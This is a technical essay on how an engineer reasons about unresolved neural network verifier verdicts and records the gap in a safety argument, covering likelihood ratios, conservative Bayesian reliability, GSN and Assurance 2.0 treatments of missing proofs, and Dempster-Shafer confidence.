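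### The likelihood ratio of an unknown

Suppose a sound verifier proves a share a of the true properties an engineer gives it, and an attack refutes a share b of the false ones. The engineer runs both on a property, such as "the network never advises 'clear of conflict' in this box", and gets neither a proof nor a counterexample. If the property is true, the attack was bound to fail, so this outcome has probability 1 − a. If the property is false, the proof was bound to fail, so the outcome has probability 1 − b. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

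L = (1 − a) / (1 − b).

By Bayes' rule, the engineer multiplies the odds that the property holds by L. The table shows two cases with invented rates. In both, the engineer checks 1,000 properties, of which 900 hold, so the prior probability is 90%.

| | Weak verifier, strong attack | Strong verifier, weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true properties proved (a) | 60% | 95% |
| Share of false properties refuted (b) | 95% | 50% |
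| True properties left unknown | 360 | 45 |
| False properties left unknown | 5 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio (L) | 8 | 0.1 |
| Probability that an unknown property holds | 98.6% | 47.4% |

In the first case, the odds that the property holds rise from 9 to 1 to 72 to 1. In the second, they fall to 0.9 to 1, so a property with an unknown verdict is slightly more likely to be false than true.

The failed attack raises the odds that the property holds, multiplying them by 1/(1 − b), which is 20 in the first case and 2 in the second. The failed proof lowers the odds, multiplying them by 1 − a, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

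A stronger verifier therefore makes each remaining unknown property more likely to be false. If the first engineer improves the verifier from 60% to 95% and keeps the same attack, L falls from 8 to 1, and the probability that an unknown property holds falls from 98.6% to 90%. But the networks are no less safe. The same five false properties remain, and the engineer now has to search only 50 unknowns for them instead of 365.

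The cause of an unknown verdict matters too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) timed software verifiers on a set of neural network programs, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts were timeouts, but almost a third came in the first seconds, because many verifiers reject a large number of the problems. If a rejection doesn't depend on whether the property is true, the missing proof doesn't change the odds that the property holds, and only the failed attack is evidence.

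### Measuring the two rates

An engineer can't calculate a and b from the verifier's log alone. On the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, for example, the verifier proved robustness for 60.28% of the images, found counterexamples for 10.76% and timed out on 14.33%. If all the images that timed out are robust, the verifier proved 81% of the true properties and the search for counterexamples refuted all the false ones. If none of them are, the verifier proved every true property and the search refuted only 43% of the false ones. The log is the same in both cases, so measuring the rates requires problems with known answers.

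A complete verifier can settle every image for a small network, so an attack's results can be compared with the correct answers. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four handwritten-digit classifiers with the same design, each trained to resist changes up to a different radius, and also ran a standard PGD attack on them. The table leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any change.

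| Radius | Images with a counterexample | Images where PGD found one | Share refuted (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.49% | 2.22% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 6.45% | 5.31% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 14.39% | 11.30% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 22.85% | 13.09% | 57% |

If the verifier proves 80% of true properties, these values of b would give an L of about 1.8 at the smallest radius and 0.5 at the largest. An unknown verdict from the same tools would therefore be mildly reassuring at the smallest radius and mildly worrying at the largest.

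Measuring a requires hard problems whose properties are certain to be true. The annual competition can't supply them, because it treats a property as true when no tool refutes it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, instead construct networks whose robustness follows from simple mathematics. One construction passes each input number x through

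t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β),

which equals t for every x between α and β. If the box of allowed inputs lies within those limits, the whole box collapses to a single point, and any network placed after this step gives one answer for all of it. Making that later network deeper or wider gives the verifier more work without changing the truth.

Another of their constructions calculates ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where the constant b is larger than c. The result can't be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately may get a negative lower bound, as interval arithmetic did for the first toy network. The share of such problems that a verifier proves is a direct measurement of a, although problems built to be difficult probably give a lower figure than ordinary ones.

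Both rates are available for one application, the Airbus networks for aircraft maintenance. The attack found all 890 unstable points, and the fast verifier proved 97.6% of the 1,110 stable ones. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, zero misses in 890 attempts is still compatible with a miss rate of about 0.3%. With that rate, L would be about 7. An unknown from a very strong verifier can therefore make the property more likely to hold if the attack is even stronger.

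### Why one network's rates may not fit another

Both rates depend on how close the property is to failing. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search for the radius at which each image stops being robust. Many queries reached the one-hour limit, particularly near that radius. Attacks are also less reliable there. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss a counterexample when the nearest one was close to the edge of the allowed region. L can therefore go up or down for properties that are close to failing, depending on which rate falls further. An average over easy and hard problems is valid for a new problem drawn from the same mix, but not for one the engineer knows is borderline.

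Training changes the rates even when the design is identical. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLU neurons each. For the one trained to have a good provable bound, their verifier settled every image, taking 3.5 seconds on average. For the one trained against attacks, it took 136 seconds on average and left 3% of the images unresolved. The difference came largely from neurons that the verifier could not show to be always active or always inactive, which averaged 121 in the first network and 546 in the second. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that ordinary training against attacks makes networks more robust, but the share of properties a verifier can prove still drops as the radius grows. The paper's own training method kept that share high at almost all the radii tested.

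How well the verifier suits the network also matters. For another of the digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier left about 1,645 of 10,000 images unresolved. A different verifier, designed alongside that network's training method, had already proved 372 of them robust. An engineer who had borrowed a high value of a from other networks would have counted those unknowns too heavily against robustness.

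Attack success rates can transfer even less well from one set of networks to another. Attacks found only about 21% of the counterexamples planted in Zhou and colleagues' networks, compared with 57–89% in Tjeng and colleagues' tests. A reviewer who suspects that a developer is dishonest should assume a rate of 21% or lower.

Unknown verdicts on the same network are also likely to be related, because loose bounds in one layer can block hundreds of proofs, and a feature of the network that makes one gradient-based search miss a violation can make the others miss violations too. Suppose each of the 600 unresolved boxes has a 98.6% chance of being free of violations. The expected number of boxes with a violation is about eight, whether or not the boxes are independent. But the chance that all 600 are free of violations is less than 0.1% if the boxes are independent, and 98.6% if either every box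 contains a violation or none does. Estimating the probability that the whole region is free of violations therefore requires judging all 600 boxes together.

### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

The likelihood ratio concerns only whether the property is true. A safety case usually also has to put an upper bound on how often violations occur if the property is false. An ordinary Bayesian analysis of this risk needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible level of risk, and few engineers could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements about the risk, and gives the worst result across all priors consistent with them.

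Zhao and colleagues show how a verifier can supply such a statement. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, and the verifier has proved that the network's answer is constant in an interval around each of several points. If ε is the share of use that falls outside these intervals, the probability of an error per input is at most ε. This holds only if the verifier has no bugs and every input in an interval really should get the same answer. The engineer assigns a probability θ to those assumptions, which gives

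P(risk ≤ ε) = θ.

Failure-free operation then adds to the initial evidence. But this statement isn't enough for the engineer with 600 unresolved boxes. If 20% of inputs fall in the boxes, ε is 20%, and one prior that fits the statement puts the risk at 20% or higher with certainty. Under that prior, a long run of clean tests is very unlikely, but no number of them can bring the risk below 20%. The method takes the worst prior, so the tests achieve nothing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that confidence can grow if the system could be free of faults, because a fault-free system would also produce a clean run.

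Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, build their method on that possibility. Let F be the probability that the software has no faults that matter for safety. If it does have faults, let q be its chance of failing on each demand. After n independent demands without a failure, the probability that the next t demands also pass is

[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ].

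Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses the value that makes this probability lowest. A very large q would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very small q would rarely cause one in future, so the worst value lies in between. The paper also proves that no prior with the same F gives a lower result than this two-point prior.

The paper's example is a safety-critical system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure. The chance of another failure-free year is above 80% with F = 0.5 and above 95% with F = 0.9. The exact lower bounds, at the worst-case q, are 82.8% and 97.4%.

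For the 600 boxes, F is the probability that they contain no violation. Suppose F is 50% and the network has passed 3,000 random tests drawn from use in the boxes. It then has at least an 82.8% chance of handling the next 3,000 inputs there correctly. That figure assumes the worst case, in which any violations occur about once in every 3,400 such inputs. If the system runs once a second and spends 20% of its time in the boxes, 3,000 inputs take only about four hours. Over much longer periods, the guarantee falls towards 50%. It never falls below F, even if the pattern of use changes or an attacker chooses the inputs, as long as the inputs stay within the boxes for which the engineer assessed F.

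A prior that looks pessimistic can give an optimistic answer. Suppose an assessor sets F = 0.5 and assumes that, if there are faults, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Faulty software would then fail half the time on average, so it would rarely survive many tests, and a clean run quickly convinces the assessor that there are no faults. After 1,000 clean demands, the predicted chance of passing another 1,000 is 99.95%, compared with 82.8% under the worst prior.

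*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to cases where testing has revealed some failures. Assessors can also divide the possible risks into several intervals and give a probability for each. The worst prior then places each interval's probability at a single point. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations, so an engineer can't reuse the worst prior for one question to answer another.

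The method has so far assumed that tests are independent. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers believed this assumption had a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but asked for more study. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that the assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. Software with an undesirably high failure rate can be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. They derived limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence and applied them to a nuclear protection system. The later result should take precedence, especially when the tests are successive inputs from one flight.

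### Whether anyone can justify the prior

Critics can object that all of this depends on a number that nobody can justify when the failures in question are rare and catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show how little testing can add. Suppose an observer starts with no useful beliefs about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

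t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Civil aircraft systems are often allowed no more than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Showing even odds of surviving that long would take 10⁹ hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years.

Starting with stronger beliefs doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer has to start with a 45.8% belief that it will last a million hours, so the test adds only about four points and the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior.

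A developer's record is a weak basis for such a prior. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is about 92%. Proofs can also be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that finding an error in one would not show whether the true failure rate is high or low.

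The likelihood ratio has the same limit. Reducing the chance that the property is false from a prior of 10% to one in a million would require an L of about 111,000. With a verifier that proves 60% of true properties, the attack could miss no more than about one false property in 280,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the attack on more than 800,000 benchmark problems with false properties, all representative of the network in question, without a miss.

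Strigini and Povyakalo argue that a probability of fault-freeness can be useful without being extremely high. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands over its life. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could try to show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that it has no faults supports the same conclusion directly. They accept that regulators would also want a limit on the damage in the other 10% of cases, but this limit can be much looser, and testing can often supply it.

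The 90% still needs a source. By the formula above, eight fault-free products out of eight would be enough, but nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest treating past products as having a failure rate close to zero. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the use of operating experience from similar systems. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions.

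Littlewood and Strigini moved towards this view. In *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) described two extreme positions, one based on statistical evidence from realistic use and the other on convincing signs that the software is free of faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that evidence of good development practice supports a probability of perfection, not a particular failure rate. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Verification competitions and benchmarks with known answers now provide some of this information for neural networks, though not for networks in service.

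The reply works best for narrow properties of small networks. The aircraft network's "clear of conflict" rule, for example, may well hold on every input, so it is reasonable to assign that a substantial probability. An image classifier already known to make mistakes can't be free of faults in that sense. Zhao and colleagues point out that some of its errors are unavoidable when people disagree about the right label. If a single violation could be catastrophic, a 10% chance that one exists is far too high.

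Reviewers who disagree about the prior can still use the same measurements. If the engineer reports a, b and the benchmark they came from, each reviewer can calculate L and apply it to their own prior.

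## How is a partly proved claim written into a safety argument?

An engineer can narrow a partly proved claim to the part that has a proof, split it into parts with different kinds of evidence, mark the unproved part as unfinished, or record that part as an accepted doubt. Each option requires the engineer to show something different. The same missing proof can also leave the main claim marked as unsupported or as true, depending on which symbol the engineer uses.

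### What the notations offer for a missing proof

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A common notation for these trees is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, defines the symbols.

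| Element | Drawing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | a claim |
| Strategy | parallelogram | the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims |
| Solution | circle | a reference to evidence |
| Context | box with rounded ends | the scope of a claim, or background to it |
| Assumption | oval with the letter A | a statement the author deliberately doesn't support |
| Undeveloped goal | rectangle with a hollow diamond below | a claim for which the author has deliberately given no argument |
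| Challenge | dashed line with an open arrowhead | a claim or piece of evidence that casts doubt on its target |
| Defeat | cross over an element or link | the element or link is no longer valid |

The Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation builds a similar tree from those three parts. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) extended both notations into a stricter method, in which every reasoning step in a finished case should be deductive, so that the claims below guarantee the claim above. This often requires a side-claim, an extra claim that justifies the step itself. For example, if an argument goes through a system's hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Proofs for 9,400 of 10,000 boxes can't guarantee a claim about the whole domain, so that step needs further support.

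In Assurance 2.0, a defeater can challenge any part of the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for working out how defeaters and gaps affect the claims above them. Each claim is true, false or unsupported, much as a verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". In an ordinary reasoning step, the upper claim is true only if the side-claim and every claim below it are true. Otherwise it is unsupported, even if a claim below it is false, because a failed argument doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong.

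Under these rules, the status of the claim "the property holds on every input" depends on how the engineer records the 600 unresolved boxes:

| Record of the 600 boxes | Status of the claim about every input |
|---|---|
| A claim with no argument yet | unsupported |
| A defeater that nobody has answered | unsupported |
| An assumption that the property holds there | true |
| A defeater accepted as a residual doubt | true |

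The verifier's results are the same in all four rows. The method requires a written justification for the last two, but a reader who looks only at the status of the main claim won't see it.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN has no "unsupported" value and treats the elements of an argument as true or false. The GSN standard leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads through the argument.

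They also note that "unsupported" sometimes amounts to "false". If the claim "the system is safe" is unsupported, the engineer has more work to do, but if the claim "the argument establishes that the system is safe" is unsupported, it is false. Certified accuracy is a claim of the second kind, so it can count unknown verdicts as failures.

In an Assurance 2.0 case, an engineer introduces evidence through two claims. The first is what they measured, such as "the verifier returned 'proved' for 9,400 boxes and 'unknown' for 600". The second is what they infer from it, such as "the property holds in those 9,400 boxes". Separating the two makes it harder to present a log that contains unknowns as a proof.

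Bloomfield and colleagues suggest judging the second step with measures such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio L from the previous section. They treat the claim as true if the value is strongly positive, unsupported if it is near zero, and false if it is strongly negative.

These rules could give too much weight to an unknown verdict because the measure ignores the prior probability. In the earlier example with a strong verifier and a weak attack, L was 0.1, so its logarithm was clearly negative, but the property still had a 47.4% chance of holding. "Unsupported" is usually the safer label for an unknown verdict.

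### Narrowing the claim

The simplest option is to claim only what the verifier proved:

- **Goal:** The network satisfies the property on every input in the 9,400 boxes listed in file F.
- **Solution:** The verifier's log, with the tool's version and settings.
- **Assumption:** The network on board gives the same outputs as the network the verifier analyzed.

When the evidence doesn't cover a claim, the GSN standard recommends first looking for more evidence. If there is none, it recommends rewording the claim to fit the existing evidence, then revisiting every higher claim that depends on it.

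The hard part of narrowing a claim is revisiting the higher claims it supports. If 20% of the inputs in use fall outside the proved boxes, a higher claim such as "the system gives safe advice in flight" loses part of its support. An engineer who narrows the claim therefore has to control what happens on those inputs. Narrowing suits the design that Grese and Pasareanu suggest in the York guidance, where guards check during operation whether an input lies in a proved region. Without a guard or another safeguard, the narrowed claim may be true but of little use.

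This option misleads when the limit is easy to miss. An engineer could write the goal as "The network satisfies the property" and attach a context box containing "Verified region, file F". The standard allows this, since context can restrict the scope of a claim. But anyone who copies the goal into a summary without the context turns it into a claim about every input, so the goal itself should state the limit.

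### Splitting the claim

The engineer can instead cover the whole domain with several kinds of evidence. Suppose that 400 of the unresolved boxes receive 15% of the inputs in use and the other 200 receive 5%. The engineer tests the first group and puts a runtime monitor and a backup on the second:

- **Main claim:** The probability that an input in use leads to a violation is at most 0.0002.
- **Proved part:** The network satisfies the property on every input in the 9,400 boxes.
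- **Tested part:** At most 15% of inputs fall in the 400 boxes, and at most 0.1% of those lead to a violation.
- **Monitored part:** At most 5% of inputs fall in the 200 boxes, and the monitor and backup let through a violation on at most 0.1% of those.
- **Side-claim:** The three groups of boxes together cover every input the system can receive.

The limit in the main claim is 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0002. As in the earlier calculation, 3,000 independent random tests without a failure would support the 0.1% limit for the tested part with 95% confidence. The engineer has to state that confidence level and give separate evidence for the 0.1% limit in the monitored part.

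The main claim is about risk because a claim about every input would not follow deductively from these parts. Passing 3,000 tests doesn't rule out a violation in the 400 boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend that an author who needs a probability put it in the claim and argue for it within the case.

The side-claim should have its own evidence, because a gap between the groups could contain a violation that no part of the argument covers. An overlap would do no harm here. A script can check that the lists of boxes leave no gaps, but the engineer also has to consider inputs outside the analyzed domain, such as those from a faulty sensor. GSN has no special symbol for a side-claim. It is better to draw it as a goal with its own evidence than as an assumption, which would leave it unsupported.

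The monitored part also needs separate claims for the cases where only the network works, only the backup works, and both work, not just a claim that one or the other will work. Bloomfield and colleagues call for these three claims for systems with two redundant parts. The last case matters because the parts might interfere with each other, as when a system keeps switching between its network and its backup.

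A split can mislead because the parts look alike in the diagram but respond differently to change. If a new flight route sends more traffic through the tested boxes, the proofs still hold, but the 15% and 0.1% figures may not. The hybrid collision avoidance system, for which Gabreau and colleagues developed argument patterns, has less of this problem because it needs only two parts, one for the boxes with a proof and one for the boxes where the original table takes over.

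### Leaving part of the claim undeveloped

The third option keeps the claim about every input and marks the gap:

- **Main goal:** The network satisfies the property on every input in the domain.
- **First sub-goal:** It does so in the 9,400 boxes, as the verifier's log shows.
- **Second sub-goal, with a hollow diamond:** It does so in the other 600 boxes.

Leaving the second sub-goal undeveloped commits the engineer to the least. The diamond shows that this sub-goal has no supporting argument, so nobody should treat the main goal as established. In Assurance 2.0, an unsupported sub-claim leaves the main claim unsupported too, and the case counts as "open", meaning unfinished. GSN has no such rule, so the main goal looks the same as a fully supported one, and in a large argument the diamond may be several pages away.

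Readers may also take the diamond to mean that the missing argument can be completed with more time. That may be right if the verifier hit a time limit on a property that holds. But if the network violates the property in even one of the 600 boxes, no sound argument for the second sub-goal exists.

Undeveloped goals are most useful in drafts, where they mark gaps in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that tools do the same by adding a side-claim such as "something missing here" to an incomplete step. The side-claim has no evidence, so it remains as a reminder of the gap.

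An engineer close to a deadline may be tempted to relabel the undeveloped goal as an assumption. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, this changes the main claim from unsupported to true without any new evidence. An assumption is a poor choice for a property that a verifier has just failed to prove, although it is reasonable for something the author has good grounds to believe but can't easily check.

### Accepting the gap as a residual doubt

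The last option is to record the 600 boxes as a defeater and explain why the system is acceptable anyway:

- **Defeater:** The verifier reached no verdict on 600 boxes, so the network may violate the property there.
- **Target:** The step from the verifier's log to the claim about the whole domain.
- **Decision:** Accepted as a residual doubt.
- **Justification:** An estimate of how often a violation could occur and how bad it could be.

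The GSN standard warns that authors can easily challenge sound evidence when the real problem is the conclusion drawn from it. Here the log is accurate, and the doubt is about what can be concluded from it about the other 600 boxes, so the challenge should target that conclusion.

By accepting the doubt, the engineer takes on the task of showing that its risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such risks into four levels:

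- A **significant** risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the engineer has to remove or reduce it.
- A **minor** risk is below the threshold, but many of them together could exceed it.
- **Manageable** risks are a group of minor ones whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible** risks are trivial even when there are many of them.

Only negligible and manageable risks may remain at the final assessment. Their example of minor risks resembles an unknown verdict, in that people review by hand the conditions about a program that an automated tool can't decide, and may make mistakes. They write of such risks that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

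The number of boxes is a poor measure of whether a system meets that standard, because cutting each of the 600 boxes in half would give 1,200 boxes with the same total risk. The engineer should compare the combined risk with the threshold. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound for all 600 boxes was 0.0002 per input, or up to 0.72 violations per hour for a system that gives advice once a second. That risk might be negligible for software that sorts holiday photos, but it is significant for collision avoidance, so the engineer can't accept it there as residual.

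The main danger is that accepting a doubt makes the claim look established. Assurance 2.0 treats an accepted residual doubt as false, so the claim "the property holds on every input" can be marked true. A small risk is a reason to deploy the system, but it isn't evidence that there are no violations. An engineer who accepts the 600 boxes should therefore make the main claim about risk, as in the split version.

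Under the GSN standard, defeaters left in a finished diagram may represent accepted doubts, but the notation has no special symbol for acceptance. The accompanying text should record who accepted each doubt and why, so that readers can tell accepted doubts from ones that nobody has dealt with.

### Whether a counterexample would change the decision

In Assurance 2.0, an argument is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remain that could change the decision. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a more practical version, which is that we cannot imagine new information that would make us revise our opinion. Indefeasibility is a standard of good justification, not of truth, because being certain of the truth would require knowing everything.

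An indefeasible case may still contain some doubts, as long as the engineer has found them and is confident that they won't change the decision. An unknown verdict can therefore be part of such a case only if the engineer has recorded it in the report and dealt with it.

For the 600 boxes, the new information is easy to imagine. Someone could run a better verifier overnight and find a counterexample in one of them. The engineer can test each version of the argument by asking what would happen next:

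- If the claim covers only the proved boxes and a backup takes over everywhere else, the decision stands, because the network is not in control where the counterexample lies.
- If the claim limits the risk, one counterexample found by a directed search doesn't refute it. The engineer would still have to check how often inputs in use come close to it.
- If the claim covers every input, the counterexample refutes it, even if the engineer had accepted the 600 boxes as a residual doubt.

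A claim about every input therefore can't be indefeasible while such a counterexample remains credible. The engineer has to finish the proof or change the claim.

Critics could say that this standard is too strict for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call it very demanding, and they address mainly traditional computer systems, leaving machine learning to other papers. They say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large network that well. The standard is more realistic for the system around the network, such as a monitor and a simple backup. This supports using designs that don't depend on the network being right.

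### Starting from the doubts

The writer of a safety argument usually tries to show that a claim is true. In eliminative argumentation, which Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed, the writer instead lists the reasons the claim might be false and tries to eliminate them one by one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed a similar method for science in 1620. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as the writer eliminates doubts.

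Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds of defeater. All three apply to the running example:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: "unless the network violates the property in one of the 600 boxes".
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: "but the verifier analyzed exact arithmetic, and the network on board rounds".
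- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning: "unless the 10,000 boxes don't cover the whole domain".

Authors should define "undercutting" and "rebutting", because usage varies. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence, which would include an incomplete proof, and "rebutting" for evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a counterexample. The GSN standard uses the terms differently and, by its own account, inconsistently.

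Even a complete proof removes only some of these doubts. Verifying the last 600 boxes would remove the first doubt in the list above, but not the one about rounding. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the method to proofs and lists doubts about claims, evidence and inferences.

An eliminative argument has the practical advantage of keeping unknown verdicts visible. The author first writes down the doubt that the network may violate the property somewhere, and that doubt stays in the argument until something removes it. The 9,400 proofs narrow the doubt to 600 boxes but don't remove it. In an ordinary argument, those boxes are missing support, which an author can easily leave out.

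Diemert and colleagues point out that listing doubts only replaces the question of whether the evidence is complete with the question of whether the list of doubts is complete. A sound verifier helps with one kind of doubt, because its unresolved boxes are a complete list of the places where a violation could be. Engineers rarely have such a list for other doubts, such as whether they chose the right property.

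Their paper also shows how to treat a missing proof. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine may contain a defect. The possible evidence is a code inspection, unit tests and a formal proof. The first two are available, but the proof is marked "UNA", for unavailable. Under one rule, inspection and testing together give moderate confidence that the routine has no defect. Under another, adding the proof would raise that confidence. Whoever writes the safety case can therefore claim moderate confidence now and show what further evidence would strengthen the case.

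This structure suits a verifier that hasn't run yet, but "UNA" would be misleading for one that ran and returned "unknown". A failed proof attempt can be evidence, and it counts against the property when the verifier is strong and the attack is weak. Diemert and colleagues' pattern can accommodate this because it accepts counter-evidence and lets the author write a rule for how much that evidence lowers confidence. They leave open how much residual doubt a level of confidence can tolerate, but argue that allowing none would be impractical because real systems almost always have some.

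Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful application of eliminative argumentation to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

### Recording doubts in practice

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. Diemert and colleagues recount that the investigation found a shared assumption had fatally undermined its safety case. Everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to criticisms of this kind of bias by the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, when it introduces the symbols for challenges and defeat. A long search that finds no counterexample in the 600 boxes could encourage the same "safe anyway" belief, which is a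 good reason to record the boxes as a doubt.

The GSN standard includes a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument relies on its design documents. A patient might have altered the pump, in which case the documents would no longer describe it. The argument gives two reasons for accepting this doubt. There are no reports of patients tampering with the pump, and its own checks would probably detect any tampering. An engineer could defend the 600 boxes similarly, by reporting a thorough search that found no counterexample and showing that a monitor would catch any violation. The second reason is stronger because it still helps if the first is wrong.

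Safety cases for advanced AI have begun to use the same ideas. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts three categories of doubt from Assurance 2.0, all about the argument and its evidence, and adds a fourth, contextual doubt, which comes from the world outside the system. For the network with 600 unresolved boxes, one such doubt is that a larger share of inputs may fall in those boxes after deployment. According to the paper, monitoring during operation can help manage contextual doubts.

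In aviation, the acceptable gap depends on what is at stake. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets assurance levels from E (lowest) to A (highest), and lower levels can require less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggested in 2020 that an author working at a lower level might replace an automated analysis with inspection by people. The author would then have to show that the inspectors are good at finding errors, instead of showing that the analysis tool is sound. Similarly, at a low level, an engineer could replace some of the missing proofs for unresolved boxes with tests.

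This exchange no longer works at the top of the scale. Bloomfield and Rushby quote US Federal Aviation Administration guidance under which catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all airplanes of one type. That is about one failure in 10⁹ hours, a rate far too low for testing to demonstrate. They argue that aviation meets the requirement because engineers have strong prior confidence that the software has no critical faults. If that confidence is 95%, a period of operation without failure makes it likely that a period ten times as long will also pass without a critical failure.

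Regulators also need only enough confidence at first to cover the first few months and the first few aircraft. Experience from these can then justify wider use. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that about 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate with this approach.

A partial proof doesn't provide the 95% by itself. The engineer also needs separate reasons to believe that the 600 boxes contain no violations, or a design that stays safe if they do.

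## Can confidence in a partly proved argument be given as a number?

The 94% is the share of the domain that has been proved, while confidence is the probability that a claim is true, so proving 94% of the boxes doesn't make it 94% likely that the property holds everywhere. If an attack found a counterexample in one of the 600 unresolved boxes, the share of proved boxes would still be 94%, but the property would not hold everywhere. An engineer with strong separate reasons to believe that the 600 boxes contain no violations could be more than 94% confident.

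Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. People can use the results to compare arguments or to see where more work would help most. Nobody has shown that the results are accurate enough to use in deciding whether a system is safe to use.

### Keeping some belief uncommitted

An ordinary probability does not represent "unknown" separately. Someone who gives a claim a 60% chance of being true must also give it a 40% chance of being false. For a claim that is either true or false, Dempster-Shafer theory instead divides a total of 1 into belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncommitted mass. These three parts seem to match a verifier's three verdicts of proved, disproved and unknown.

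Suppose the claim is that the 600 boxes contain no violations, and the engineer has two pieces of evidence. A long search found no counterexample, which the engineer scores as 0.6 belief and 0.4 uncommitted. The verifier's bounds were improving in most of the boxes when time ran out but had stalled in a few, which the engineer scores as 0.3 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other:

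| | Bounds: true (0.3) | Bounds: false (0.2) | Bounds: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search: true (0.6)** | 0.18, true | 0.12, conflict | 0.30, true |
| **Search: uncommitted (0.4)** | 0.12, true | 0.08, false | 0.20, uncommitted |

The rule discards the conflicting 0.12 and divides the rest by 0.88, so the total is 1 again. The combined belief is 0.68, the disbelief is 0.09, and 0.23 stays uncommitted.

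The claim about every input also depends on the 9,400 proofs being correct. The engineer assigns that 0.98 belief and leaves 0.02 uncommitted in case the verifier has a bug. Both claims must be true, so their beliefs multiply if the claims are independent. The last step applies the conclusion about exact arithmetic to the onboard network, which rounds. The engineer gives this step 0.9, which reduces belief and disbelief by a tenth each and adds the amount removed to the uncommitted mass.

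| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations in the 600 boxes | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| No violations anywhere, in exact arithmetic | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| No violations anywhere, on the deployed network | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

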